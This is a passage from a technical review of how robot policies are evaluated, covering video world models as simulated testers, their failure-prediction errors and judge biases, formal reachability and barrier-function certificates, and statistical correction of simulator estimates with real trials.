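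One study tested a learned world model with eight versions of one Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each run lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure. The world model ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

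The success rates measured in real trials are also uncertain. With one trial per combination, the measured rate for a policy that succeeds half the time has a typical error of 5.6 points. The study therefore supports the model's ability to separate policies that differ clearly, but gives little evidence about policies a few points apart.

Choromanski and colleagues then used an image-editing model to alter the photograph from the overhead camera, and a second version of Veo to fill in the other three views to match. The edits added a coloured cloth as a background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The researchers rebuilt these scenes on a real table to check the predictions.

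For the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes, the video model correctly predicted that the toys would affect performance least, the background more, and the unfamiliar object most. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06, or 6 percentage points. These numbers come from one policy under five conditions. With so few conditions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.1 to 0.99, so the correct order is stronger evidence than the coefficient.

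The model also predicted fairly well how five versions of the policy would compare under each kind of change except the unfamiliar object, where all five did badly and there was little difference to predict. In the videos, the policy often reached for a more familiar object, such as a banana, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, which helps to explain the poor results.

### Searching edited scenes for unsafe behaviour

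In predictive red teaming, the same editing tools add hazards to a scene without endangering anyone. An earlier version, by Majumdar and colleagues, estimated a policy's performance in an edited scene from how unusual the first image looked. Choromanski and colleagues instead run the policy through the whole episode and observe what it does.

The search covers only cases where the outcome depends on how the robot acts. An instruction to pour bleach over a computer, for example, needs no simulation because a fixed filter could refuse it. A language model checked that each proposed scene contained a hazard, that neither the image nor the instruction alone was enough to resolve it, and that the situation was ambiguous.

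In one generated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop on a pair of scissors, which could break the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

As with an adversary's attack, reproducing a failure shows that the policy can fail in that way but not how often it does, and the search may have missed other dangerous behaviours.

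### RoboWorld and PrimeSim

Jeon and colleagues compared their system with RoboArena, a benchmark in which different laboratories test the same policies on real robot arms. They ran eight publicly available policies inside the video model, starting from the first images of RoboArena episodes, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each run from 0 to 5. The scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard and a rank correlation of 0.970. Swapping two neighbouring policies in an otherwise identical ranking would give a rank correlation of 0.976.

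Much of Jeon and colleagues' work went into preventing drift. During training, a video model normally predicts the next image from real past images, but during a test it must use its own imperfect ones. They therefore had the model partly clean up a noisy image and then learn to predict from the result. In a small experiment, the model instead started from noisy real images in half of the training cases, which kept the match between commands and their effects. Removing either technique made the generated wrist-camera video less realistic.

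The 0-to-5 score measures progress on the task, so its high correlation with the leaderboard does not measure the gap between predicted and real success rates. When only complete successes were counted, the Pearson correlation fell to 0.901, with a 95% interval of about 0.54 to 0.98 for the eight policies.

They also edited the starting images to look like spacecraft cabins, mine tunnels and other places where testing is impractical. The policies' scores in these scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. Because the leaderboard comes from ordinary rooms, this suggests that the edits did not disturb the ranking, but it does not show whether the policies would rank the same way in a real mine.

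*PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. The model can generate coherent runs of up to 105 seconds. To keep long runs consistent, it stores the first image, a sparse record of the distant past and a dense record of the last few moments. Its attention mechanism also links each image only to the command that produced it, so that commands from other moments do not interfere.

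Success rates in PrimeSim had a correlation of 0.99 with those in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator. This compares two simulators, so it doesn't account for the differences between LIBERO and a real robot. The success rates in the two simulators could also differ greatly in absolute terms despite the high correlation.

### How much a correlation over eight policies can establish

The correlation between estimated and true success rates depends on how much the policies differ as well as on how accurate the evaluator is. Suppose an evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points and are unrelated to the true success rates. If eight policies have true rates from 10% to 80%, ten points apart, the expected correlation is about 0.94. If the eight are successive versions of one policy with rates from 60% to 67%, one point apart, it is about 0.28. The evaluator is equally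 accurate in both cases, but only the second resembles the choice an engineer faces during training.

An evaluator can also have a high correlation while getting every close comparison wrong. The table shows six invented policies, three weak and three strong, and an evaluator that reverses the order within each group.

| Policy | True success rate | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
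| 3 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 0% | 10% |

The Pearson correlation is 0.98 because the gap between the groups dominates it, but the rank correlation is only 0.54. An engineer who trusted the evaluator would pick policy 3 and lose 10 points of success rate. Viola proved a bound that, at a Pearson correlation this high, at least rules out picking the worst of the six policies.

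Averaging over tasks also helps. If a video model underrates a policy on folding and overrates it on pouring, the errors partly cancel in an overall score. Jeon and colleagues found that the correlation rose as they added trials from more scenes and tasks. This supports using such a model to rank general-purpose policies, which is a weaker claim than saying it can predict how well each policy does on a given task.

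### What makes a video model a good evaluator

Ma and colleagues studied this question with WMBench, a collection of 2,989 recorded robot runs on eight kinds of task. They gathered 324,000 generated video segments from entries to a public competition, which amounts to about 11,000 to 16,000 complete runs at 20 to 30 segments each. People compared each generated run with the real one and scored it from 0 to 3. A run with the right outcome scored 3 if the video was faithful and 2 if it was flawed. A run with the wrong outcome scored 1 if the video was stable and 0 if it was unstable.

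They conclude that following the robot's commands faithfully over long runs matters more than producing realistic pictures. Some of their evidence strongly supports this. A measure of background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45 with the human score, because a model that ignores every command and outputs a still picture has a perfectly steady background.

Drift over time was also severe. For the open model Wan 2.1, the statistical distance between generated and real video (lower is better) rose from 197 in the first eight seconds of a 40-second run to 321 in the last eight. Adding a memory of the first image and of earlier motion reduced these distances to 35 and 98.

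How the commands were given to the model also made a large difference. Ma and colleagues measured how closely the generated arm followed the real arm's path. A model that received the commands as a separate list scored 0.162, barely above the 0.158 of a model that received no commands. Drawing the planned position of the robot's hand as a picture aligned with the camera image raised the score to 0.353.

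Other findings fit the study's conclusion less well. Of the groups of measures, visual fidelity correlated most strongly with the human score, with an average correlation of 0.78. Even sharpness and aesthetic appeal correlated strongly with the human score. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring rule, which gives an extra point to a video that looks faithful, whatever the outcome. The study shows that a good picture in the first few seconds is not enough, but it does not cleanly separate the effect of visual quality from the effect of following commands.

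Ma and colleagues used these lessons to build GigaWorld-1, which scored 14.9% higher than the best general-purpose video model they tested. The score averages six measures of video quality, including one whose correlation with the human score was only 0.11, so the gain does not mean that predictions of success became 14.9% more accurate. In a more direct test on four tasks, GigaWorld-1's predicted success rates were closer to the real rates than those of three models from the competition, which often overestimated them.

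### Seven models that get failures wrong

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It tests whether policies fail in a video model for the same reasons and in the same places as they do elsewhere. In the main experiment, five policies attempted 20 two-armed tasks, 50 times each, in the physics simulator RoboTwin. The researchers ran the same policies from matching starts in seven video models. They also reran the simulator to see how much the results vary by chance.

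Experts classified failures as planning failures, in which the policy went for the wrong object or did things in the wrong order, or execution failures, in which it tried the right action but carried it out badly. They also recorded the stage of the task at which each run went wrong. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to a scene that sharply reduce success, and checked whether the video models predicted the drop.

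| Measure | Seven video models | Simulator rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | −0.31 to 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Error in how often each type of failure occurs | 15.9 to 33.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Correlation of failure rates at each stage | −0.12 to 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Right direction of change, object moved | 49% to 69% | 100% |
| Right direction of change, object rotated | 26% to 59% | 95% |
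| Right direction of change, object resized | 29% to 76% | 100% |

The rerun shows that chance explains little of the video models' error. Even the model with the best success-rate correlation, 0.60, had a correlation of only 0.05 for the stage at which policies failed. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed in 66% of runs while grasping the small block and in 16% while placing a block. One video model predicted 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on it would have collected more training data on placing when the policy needed to improve at grasping.

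The models are even less useful for finding when a small scene change makes a policy unreliable. Across 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes and seven models, 95.2% of the predictions understated the size of the change in success rate. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that it would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

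Zhang and colleagues chose these pairs because success in the simulator had changed by at least 30 points. Almost any inaccurate predictor will understate changes selected for being large, so the 95.2% would probably be lower for scenes chosen at random. The understatement still matters, because a safety test has to find sharp drops. The scores for direction are low partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong.

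The correlations are much lower than those of Jeon and colleagues, and several differences between the studies may contribute. Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations within each task and averaged them, so errors on different tasks could not cancel. Three of their five policies were versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data. They did not test Veo, RoboWorld, PrimeSim or GigaWorld-1, and their main reference was a simulator rather than a real robot. Their study therefore doesn't refute the earlier results, but it does show that none of those results can replace a check on the model, tasks and policies an engineer plans to use.

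NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 appears in both benchmarks. It had the best video quality of the existing models that Ma and colleagues compared, but the largest error in failure types of the seven that Zhang and colleagues tested. The two teams adapted the model differently, so the comparison is loose, but it is another reason not to choose an evaluator by its video scores.

### Imagined success

A world model makes a particularly harmful error when it generates a video of the robot succeeding with commands that fail in reality. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took the commands from successful recordings, altered them partway through (for instance, by weakening the grip or opening the hand too early), and executed them to see what really happened.

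Some world models output a predicted value as well as images. One such model gave an average value of 0.601 to 484 altered runs that had failed in the LIBERO simulator, and 0.603 to the matching successful runs. Its values gave almost no indication of which commands would work. In 79% of the failed runs, the value was above 0.5.

Xu and colleagues adapted a video model to a scene in which a real robot arm picks up a cup, using only successful demonstrations. They then gave the model commands that had failed on the robot. In 65 of 71 cases, the last predicted image was closer to a recorded success than to a recorded failure, by an automatic measure of similarity. In one example, the real hand lets go of the cup while the generated hand keeps holding it.

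The automatic measure overstates how often the models predict success for failed commands. Three outside raters watched 15 predictions for failed commands without knowing which model had made them. By majority vote, they judged that 8 of the 15 looked like successes, whereas the automatic measure had counted 13.

The training data offer an explanation. Most recordings come from skilled operators who nearly always succeed, so a model rarely sees what happens when a grip is too weak. Xu and colleagues make the point precisely for a predictor $f(x,a)$ of success from a situation $x$ and an action $a$. If the data contain only one action $\pi(x)$ for each situation, define a second predictor that ignores the action:

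$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x)).$$

On every recorded example, $h$ and $f$ give the same output, so the training loss does not favour the predictor that uses the action. A real network may still learn something about actions from similar situations, but a low training error is no evidence that it has. The same lack of examples probably explains why *StressDream* could not generate collisions in its driving test.

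### Training on executed failures

An obvious fix is to add failures to the training data. About half of the recordings in WMBench come from policies rather than human operators, and they include failed runs. Xu and colleagues found that the kind of failure matters. They trained one copy of a model on 140 failures from a policy's own runs and another on 140 failures made by altering successful recordings. Both copies had the same successful runs and the same amount of training. The average gap in predicted value between successful and failed commands was 0.014 for the copy trained on the policy's own failures and 0.124 for the copy trained on altered recordings.

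An altered recording is identical to the original until the change, so the pair gives the model two outcomes from the same situation. This may be why altered recordings are more useful, though the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing.

On the real arm, training the video model on altered runs reduced the number of failed commands for which its predictions looked like successes from 27 to 10 out of 30. The outside raters, who saw half of these cases, judged none of the repaired model's predictions to be successes. The training set contained 90 failed runs, 24 altered runs that still succeeded and 31 ordinary successes, all executed on the robot. The repair therefore requires some of the real trials that the video model was meant to avoid, and engineers can't collect dangerous failures this way.

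A repair can also appear to work because the model now predicts failure more often, even for successful runs. In the simulator, the repaired model gave a value above 0.5 to 30% of failed runs, compared with 80% after ordinary further training, but the share of successful runs that it rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. On a set of longer tasks, it rated only 2.5% of failures as successes but 99% of successes as failures. An evaluator needs both error rates to be low. Xu and colleagues did not test whether their repair improves the ranking of policies.

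### Why some models predict too much success and others too little

Two opposite errors are at work in generated runs. Let $p$ be a policy's real success rate. Suppose the video model turns a share $\alpha$ of real failures into successes and a share $\beta$ of real successes into failures. The predicted success rate is then

$$\hat p=\alpha(1-p)+(1-\beta)p=\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,p.$$

Predicting success in runs that would have failed raises $\alpha$. Visual faults raise $\beta$, for example when an object vanishes from the gripper in a run that would have succeeded. The table shows two hypothetical models.

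| Real success rate | Model with $\alpha=0.05$, $\beta=0.35$ | Model with $\alpha=0.45$, $\beta=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 55% |
| 80% | 53% | 85% |

The first model resembles Veo, whose predictions were too low. Choromanski and colleagues report that Veo simulates contact poorly, especially with small objects, and they show a video in which an object appears from nowhere. The second resembles the competition models that Ma and colleagues found predicted success rates that were too high. The direction of the bias can depend on the policy, since the second model would predict a 95% success rate for a policy that never fails.

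Both models rank policies perfectly as long as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every policy, which explains how a high correlation can coexist with a large absolute error. Both also shrink every difference between policies or scenes, so the real gap of 60 points becomes 36 in the first model and 30 in the second. This may partly explain why the models in *WorldFailBench* understated sharp drops. A fall of 100 points that appears as 20 corresponds to $\alpha+\beta=0.8$.

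Rankings can go wrong when the model's error rates differ between policies. Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise reaches for the wrong object, a failure the model shows correctly in nine cases out of ten. Another succeeds 50% of the time and otherwise fails because its grip is slightly loose, which the model turns into a success in six cases out of ten. If the model also turns one in ten real successes into failures for both policies ($\beta = 0.1$), the predicted success rates are 58% and 75%, so the worse policy ranks higher. An engineer can check for this by replaying a sample of each policy's real failures in the video model.

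### Errors of the automatic judge

Errors by the judge add to errors in the video. If the judge passes a share $u$ of failed videos and fails a share $v$ of successful ones, it multiplies the differences in success rate between policies by a further factor of $1-u-v$.

Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to give their 0-to-3 score and compared its scores with people's on more than 5,000 videos. The two scores were the same in 87.8% of cases and two levels apart in 0.8%. This is good agreement for comparing whole video models, where errors average out. Vision-language models did much worse at judging whether contact between robot and object looked physically right, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.11 with the human score.

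Small changes to a judge's instructions can have a large effect on its results. Jeon and colleagues instructed their judge, GPT-4o, to determine success from the two fixed cameras and to use the wrist camera only to spot faults in the video. When they let it use all three views for both tasks, the rank correlation with the leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.862. Replacing GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also lowered the Pearson correlation, from 0.989 to 0.944.

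Their scoring scale also relies on a guess about what a broken video would have shown. A run in which the video breaks down as the gripper touches the object earns 3 points, while a run in which the robot comes near the object without touching it earns 2. This avoids penalising the policy for the model's faults, but it also gives credit to a policy that might have dropped the object a second later. The scale would therefore favour policies that reach objects easily and then fumble them.

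Judges are least useful when failures are rare. Zhang and colleagues had two vision-language models label each video, and people agreed with 97% of a sample of the labels on which both models agreed. Suppose a judge catches every failure but wrongly labels 3% of successful runs as failures. For a policy that fails once in 100 runs, the reported failure rate would be about 4%, and three out of four reported failures would be false alarms. A person could review those few videos and remove the false alarms. But if a generated video wrongly showed the robot holding the cup, the reviewer could not tell from the video that the real robot would have dropped it.

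## Error bounds, certificates and correction with real trials

None of the estimates described so far comes with a limit on its error. A video model may predict a success rate of 70%, or a safety critic a margin of 2 metres, but an engineer cannot tell from the number how far off it could be. Four kinds of method supply such a limit: testing the network on random states, proving a limit on its error, proving the policy safe through a separate function, and comparing predictions with real trials.

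### Shrinking a safe set until every sampled run survives

A learned safety value, such as the one DeepReach trains, marks a state as safe if the predicted margin is positive, but it will be wrong about some states. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) corrects for this by raising the threshold. The method draws $N$ random states and simulates the policy from each. If any run fails, the threshold rises to the highest predicted margin among the failed starts, which discards those states and all others rated no safer. The method then draws $N$ fresh states from the remaining set and repeats the test until every run in a batch succeeds. In practice this took three or four batches. This is a form of scenario optimisation, which replaces a condition on infinitely many states with the same condition on a random sample.

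The size of the batch follows from the earlier formula for failure-free test runs. To show with confidence $1-\beta$ that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the set is unsafe, the program needs

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\beta=0.001$, $N$ is 6,905, so 6,905 safe runs support the claim, with 99.9% confidence, that less than 0.1% of the set is unsafe. $N$ does not depend on the number of state dimensions or the quality of the network. A poor network can pass the same test, but only after losing more of its safe set.

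Each new batch gives a bad set another chance to pass, so over four batches the risk could reach 0.4%. Lin and Bansal make this risk negligible by setting $\beta=10^{-16}$, which is practical because $N$ grows only with the logarithm of $1/\beta$. The formula above then requires about 36,800 runs per batch, and the looser formula they used in 2022 requires 75,683.

They tried the method on a rocket with six state variables that must reach a landing zone, and on the nine-variable problem of three vehicles avoiding each other. To check each corrected set, they simulated runs from a million new states in it, and five failed in each case, where the guarantee allowed 1,000. The correction removed 26% of the learned safe set for the three vehicles, compared with at most 10% for a well-trained network controlling a single car, so DeepReach was probably less accurate in nine dimensions than in the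 car's three.

A single threshold for the whole state space can shrink the safe set more than necessary. In one experiment with a deliberately under-trained network, the errors clustered around one heading of the car, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. Lin and Bansal then trained another network to predict where the errors lay and corrected ten groups of states separately, which enlarged the recovered set by 35%.

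### Accepting a few failures

The 2022 method keeps discarding states until no sampled run fails, so one stray failure can cost a large part of the set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, instead accept $k$ failures among $N$ runs and weaken the claim to match. The unsafe share is at most $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\beta$, if

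$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta.$$

Showing with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 6,905 runs if none fail, about 9,230 if one fails, and about 16,450 if five fail. In the three-vehicle problem, lowering the guaranteed share of safe states from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set by 45%.

Conformal prediction leads to the same formula. It uses a network's errors on held-out examples to derive a guarantee about new examples from the same distribution. Lin and Bansal prove that its common form, split conformal prediction, reduces to scenario optimisation, so applying both adds nothing.

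Improving the network can recover more of the set. Lin and Bansal retrained theirs on margins from simulated runs, weighting errors that overrate safety 1,000 times as heavily as errors that underrate it. The table shows the volume of the set that they could guarantee to be 99.99% safe.

| System | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket | 0.334 | 0.366 |
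| Rocket with no-go zones | 0 | 0.19 |

The guarantee is about the unsafe share of the set under the sampling distribution, not the failure rate in use. Suppose the unsafe 0.1% lies in one corner that the robot visits 50 times as often as random sampling does. Then 5% of the states the robot meets are unsafe. The simulated runs also contained no adversary, and both papers leave worst-case disturbances to later work.

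### Bounding the equation error everywhere

Random samples can miss a small region of bad states altogether. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a limit that holds at every state in a chosen region. The limit applies to the error that DeepReach reduces in training, the amount by which the network violates the reachability equation. If this error never exceeds $\varepsilon_2$, and the network's value at the final time $T$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_1$, then

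$$\big|V_\theta(x,t)-V(x,t)\big|\le\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

The equation error is an error in the rate at which the value changes, so it adds at most $\varepsilon_2$ to the error in the predicted value for each remaining second. If $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.1 metres, $\varepsilon_2$ is 0.2 metres per second and two seconds remain, the predicted margin is within 0.5 metres of the true one. A car with a predicted margin of +0.8 metres can therefore avoid the wall with at least 0.3 metres to spare. If the predicted margin is +0.4 metres, the true margin could be as low as −0.1 metres, so the bound does not establish whether the car can avoid the wall.

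This bound covers the largest error anywhere in the region, whereas the Bellman error, which proved a poor guide to a critic's accuracy, is an average. The fixed time horizon also limits how much errors can accumulate.

Solanki and colleagues use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a formula, to prove the error bound. The solver searches for a state and time at which the error is too large. If it proves that none exists, the bound holds. If it finds one, they train the network further, with a tenth of the samples drawn near that point, and run the solver again.

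The paper's case study has two state variables, the position and speed of an object whose acceleration is the command. The network has a single hidden layer of 16 neurons, and the horizon is one second.

| Bound attempted | Solver time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 23 minutes | proved |
| 0.27 | 22 seconds | counterexample |
| 0.27, after more training | 46 minutes | proved |
| 0.243 | 92 minutes | proved |
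| 0.219 | 4 minutes | counterexample |

More training could not bring the error below 0.219, so 0.243 was the best bound. This bound is loose because the function that defines the object's starting set is only −0.5 at the set's centre.

Tightening the bound from 0.30 to 0.243 quadrupled the solver's time. The solver checks the bound over a continuous region by cutting the region into boxes, and the number of boxes can grow exponentially with dimension, as with a grid. Every neuron also adds nonlinear terms to the formula. DeepReach normally uses three layers of 512 neurons, far more than this solver can handle.

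### Tighter bounds for a fixed controller

Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, obtains much tighter bounds by comparing the equation error with the running cost. Let $V(x)$ be the total cost that a fixed controller accumulates from state $x$, at a rate $\omega$ per second, and let $\hat V$ be the network's estimate. Along any run, the estimate changes at the rate $-\omega+r$, where $r$ is the equation error. Adding up these changes until the system comes to rest gives

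$$V(x)-\hat V(x)=\int_0^\infty r\,dt.$$

If $|r|\le\varepsilon\,\omega$ at every state, the integral is at most $\varepsilon$ times the total cost, so the estimate's relative error is at most $\varepsilon$. A constant bound on $|r|$ would not be enough, because even a tiny error per second can add up without limit over an infinite run.

For a pendulum and a network with 400 neurons, Liu proved $\varepsilon=0.000033$ in two minutes. The estimate of the policy's cost is therefore proven to be within 0.0033% of the true cost at every state in the region tested. Doubling the number of neurons lowered $\varepsilon$ to 0.000018 and raised the time to eight minutes. The pendulum has only two state variables, and Liu still considers such proofs difficult for systems with more.

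*Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton--Jacobi--Isaacs Equations* (2026) derives similar bounds on the probability that a noisy system reaches a given set. An equation error of up to $\eta$ widens the bounds by $\eta$ for each second of the horizon. Over ten seconds, $\eta=0.0001$ raises the upper bound by 0.001. This increase is acceptable when evaluating a policy that fails in 5% of runs, but too large to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

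An alternative that takes less computation is to sample the equation error. *ConDR* (2026) measures it at 200,000 random points and derives a limit that holds on 99% of the region with 99.9% confidence. The paper does not present the result as a formal certificate, because the proof of the value bound requires the limit to hold everywhere and a run may pass through the remaining 1%.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

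A certificate is a function whose properties prove that a policy is stable or safe. It does not estimate the return or the failure rate. Let $g(x)$ be the state that follows $x$ when the policy chooses the action. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else in a region, and satisfies

$$V(g(x))<V(x)$$

at every state except the target. If runs also stay inside the region, the state settles at the target. To establish this, engineers usually keep only the states where $V$ is below some level that it does not reach at the region's edge.

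A barrier function $h$ proves that runs avoid failure. It must be at least zero at every permitted starting state and negative at every failure state. Whenever $h(x)\ge0$, the next state $g(x)$ must also satisfy $h(g(x))\ge0$. Every run from a permitted starting state therefore keeps $h$ at least zero and never reaches a failure state.

For the car that brakes at 4 m/s², with $x$ now its distance from the wall and $v$ its speed, $h=x-v^2/8$ is a barrier function. As the car brakes, its distance from the wall and its stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so $h$ stays constant. At 10 metres and 8 m/s, $h$ is +2, which proves that the car never hits the wall. If the policy brakes at only 2 m/s², $h$ falls at every step and the proof fails. The corresponding function for that policy is $x-v^2/4$, which is −6 at the same start. A policy may still be safe when a candidate function fails,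 because another function might pass.

Certificate functions for complicated robots are too hard to derive by hand, so engineers train a network to represent one, often together with the controller. The training loss penalises violations of the certificate's conditions at sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for violations, and the program adds any counterexamples to the training data. Training and verification repeat until the verifier proves that no violations remain.

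*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verifier does this. Suppose a quantity $F$, such as the drop in $V$ over one step, must be positive throughout a box of states. The verifier computes a linear function that is never above $F$ in that box, because the minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate. If the function is $0.5x_1-0.2x_2+0.3$ and both variables range from −1 to 1, its minimum is −0.4, which doesn't show whether $F$ is positive throughout the box. Over the half of the box where $x_1\ge0$, the minimum is +0.1, so $F$ is positive there. The verifier then splits the other half and computes tighter functions for the pieces.

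A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once, and Li and colleagues report that SMT solvers scale poorly by comparison. Liu's proofs used this verifier, which can run out of time and return "unknown".

### The largest systems with proofs

Formally verified systems are still small. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) verifies one of the largest, a drone with six state variables that moves only in a vertical plane. The proof covers only forward invariance, meaning that a drone that starts in a certain set of states stays in it. This can support a safety claim but does not show that the drone settles into a hover. The paper also trains a controller for a drone that moves in three dimensions, apparently without a formal proof.

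The same work shows that simulated evidence can fall far short of proof. Planar drone controllers trained without the counterexample loop always passed a check based on simulated trajectories but never passed the stricter checks. The certificates may have had small violations that the simulations missed, or the verifier may have been unable to prove conditions that were true.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) tested its method on six systems with bounded disturbances. It describes scaling to very high dimensions as an open problem, because the computation needed for verification grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

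Verification can fail to finish even for a system with two state variables. In a comparison in *Hyperlyve* (2026), the verifier that Liu used explored 136 million search nodes in two hours without completing the proof for a network of 50 neurons. Hyperlyve, a verifier built for Lyapunov networks, verified a network of 80 neurons in 25 minutes. The number of neurons alone does not determine the difficulty, since Liu's proof for 800 neurons took only eight minutes. These examples are still far smaller than a humanoid with 54 state variables.

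### Removing an evaluator's bias with real trials

Proofs require equations of motion, which nobody has for a robot arm that folds cloth from camera images. Engineers can instead run a cheap evaluator, such as a simulator or video model, on many cases and carry out real trials on a few of them. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining the two. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robot arms. If $f$ is the evaluator's prediction for a case and $Y$ the real outcome, the estimate is

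$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j-f_j\big),$$

where the first sum covers the $N$ cases with predictions alone and the second covers the $n$ paired trials.

Suppose a simulator predicts a success rate of 70% over 2,000 cases. On 50 further cases, it predicts 72% and the real robot succeeds in 60%. The simulator overestimates success by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is $70-12=58\%$. This is lower than the 60% from the real trials alone because those 50 cases were slightly easier than average in simulation.

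If the paired cases are a random sample of the conditions of interest, the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is. A bad simulator only makes it noisier. The variances of the two estimates are

$$\text{combined: }\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N},\qquad\text{real trials alone: }\frac{\sigma^2_Y}{n}.$$

With plenty of simulation, the combined estimate is better only if the difference $Y-f$ varies less than $Y$. The correction removes a constant bias, but errors that change unpredictably from case to case still make the estimate worse.

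In the example, the simulator averages 72% and the robot 60% over the 50 trials, but these averages don't determine how many trials the two disagree on. An estimate from the real trials alone has a typical error of 6.9 points.

| Trials with different outcomes | Typical error of the combined estimate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 50 | 5.5 points |
| 12 of 50 | 6.8 points |
| 20 of 50 | 8.8 points |

With eight disagreements, the 50 paired trials are worth about 80 real ones. With 20, the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator.

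### How many real trials the correction saves

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a real arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot policy that they trained further on seven objects. They scored each run between 0 and 1 for partial progress, and each estimate used 60 paired trials.

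| Test | Correlation | Variance of real score | Variance of difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

In the last test, the simulator's average score was only five points below the real average of 98%. The simulator was still useless, because the policy nearly always succeeded and the simulator could not predict its few failures.

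The savings in the first two rows are smaller than we would expect from the variances alone. On that basis, 60 paired trials of the tomato policy could be worth about 115 real ones. But Badithela and colleagues use confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, and this guarantee uses up part of the gain. An alternative method, control variates, adjusts the simulator's influence according to its correlation with the real results. Its intervals were sometimes narrower, but in tests on artificial data they could miss the true mean more often than their stated confidence allowed.

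The same limits apply to video models. The hypothetical model from the previous section turns 5% of failures into successes and 35% of successes into failures. Using it cuts the variance from 0.24 to 0.19 for a policy that succeeds 60% of the time, but raises the variance from 0.05 to 0.23 for a policy that succeeds 95% of the time.

Each policy needs its own paired trials. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found that every policy tested succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Correcting one policy's results with the bias measured on another could therefore leave an error of up to 22 points. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that work combining simulation with real trials has not addressed how to compare policies.

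A tester may want to stop as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough, but checking an ordinary interval after every trial raises the chance that it misses the true value. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulator predictions with intervals that stay valid however often the tester checks them. So far they have demonstrated the method only on synthetic examples.

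Better scoring can save more real trials than a simulator can. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a test that needed about 45% fewer real trials because it graded progress instead of recording only success or failure. Neither better scoring nor a simulator can establish that failures are extremely rare. If all 60 paired runs succeed, the real failure rate could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence, whatever the simulator predicts.

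### Bootstrap intervals for fitted Q evaluation

When the engineer has a log but cannot run real trials, the bootstrap can estimate how much the result depends on which runs the log contains. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, draw whole runs from the log at random, with replacement, to build a new log of the same size. They repeat fitted Q evaluation on, say, 100 such logs and record how far each result lies from the original estimate.

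If the original estimate is 150 and 90% of the differences lie between −12 and +9, the 90% interval is 141 to 162. The method subtracts the differences from the original estimate because it assumes that the original estimate differs from the true value in the same way that the resampled estimates differ from the original.

Hao and colleagues resample whole runs instead of single steps because steps within a run depend on one another. In a small grid world, resampling runs came close to the true error distribution, while resampling steps gave a badly wrong estimate of it. To save computing time, each resampled log can repeat a small number of distinct runs, such as 10 out of 100.

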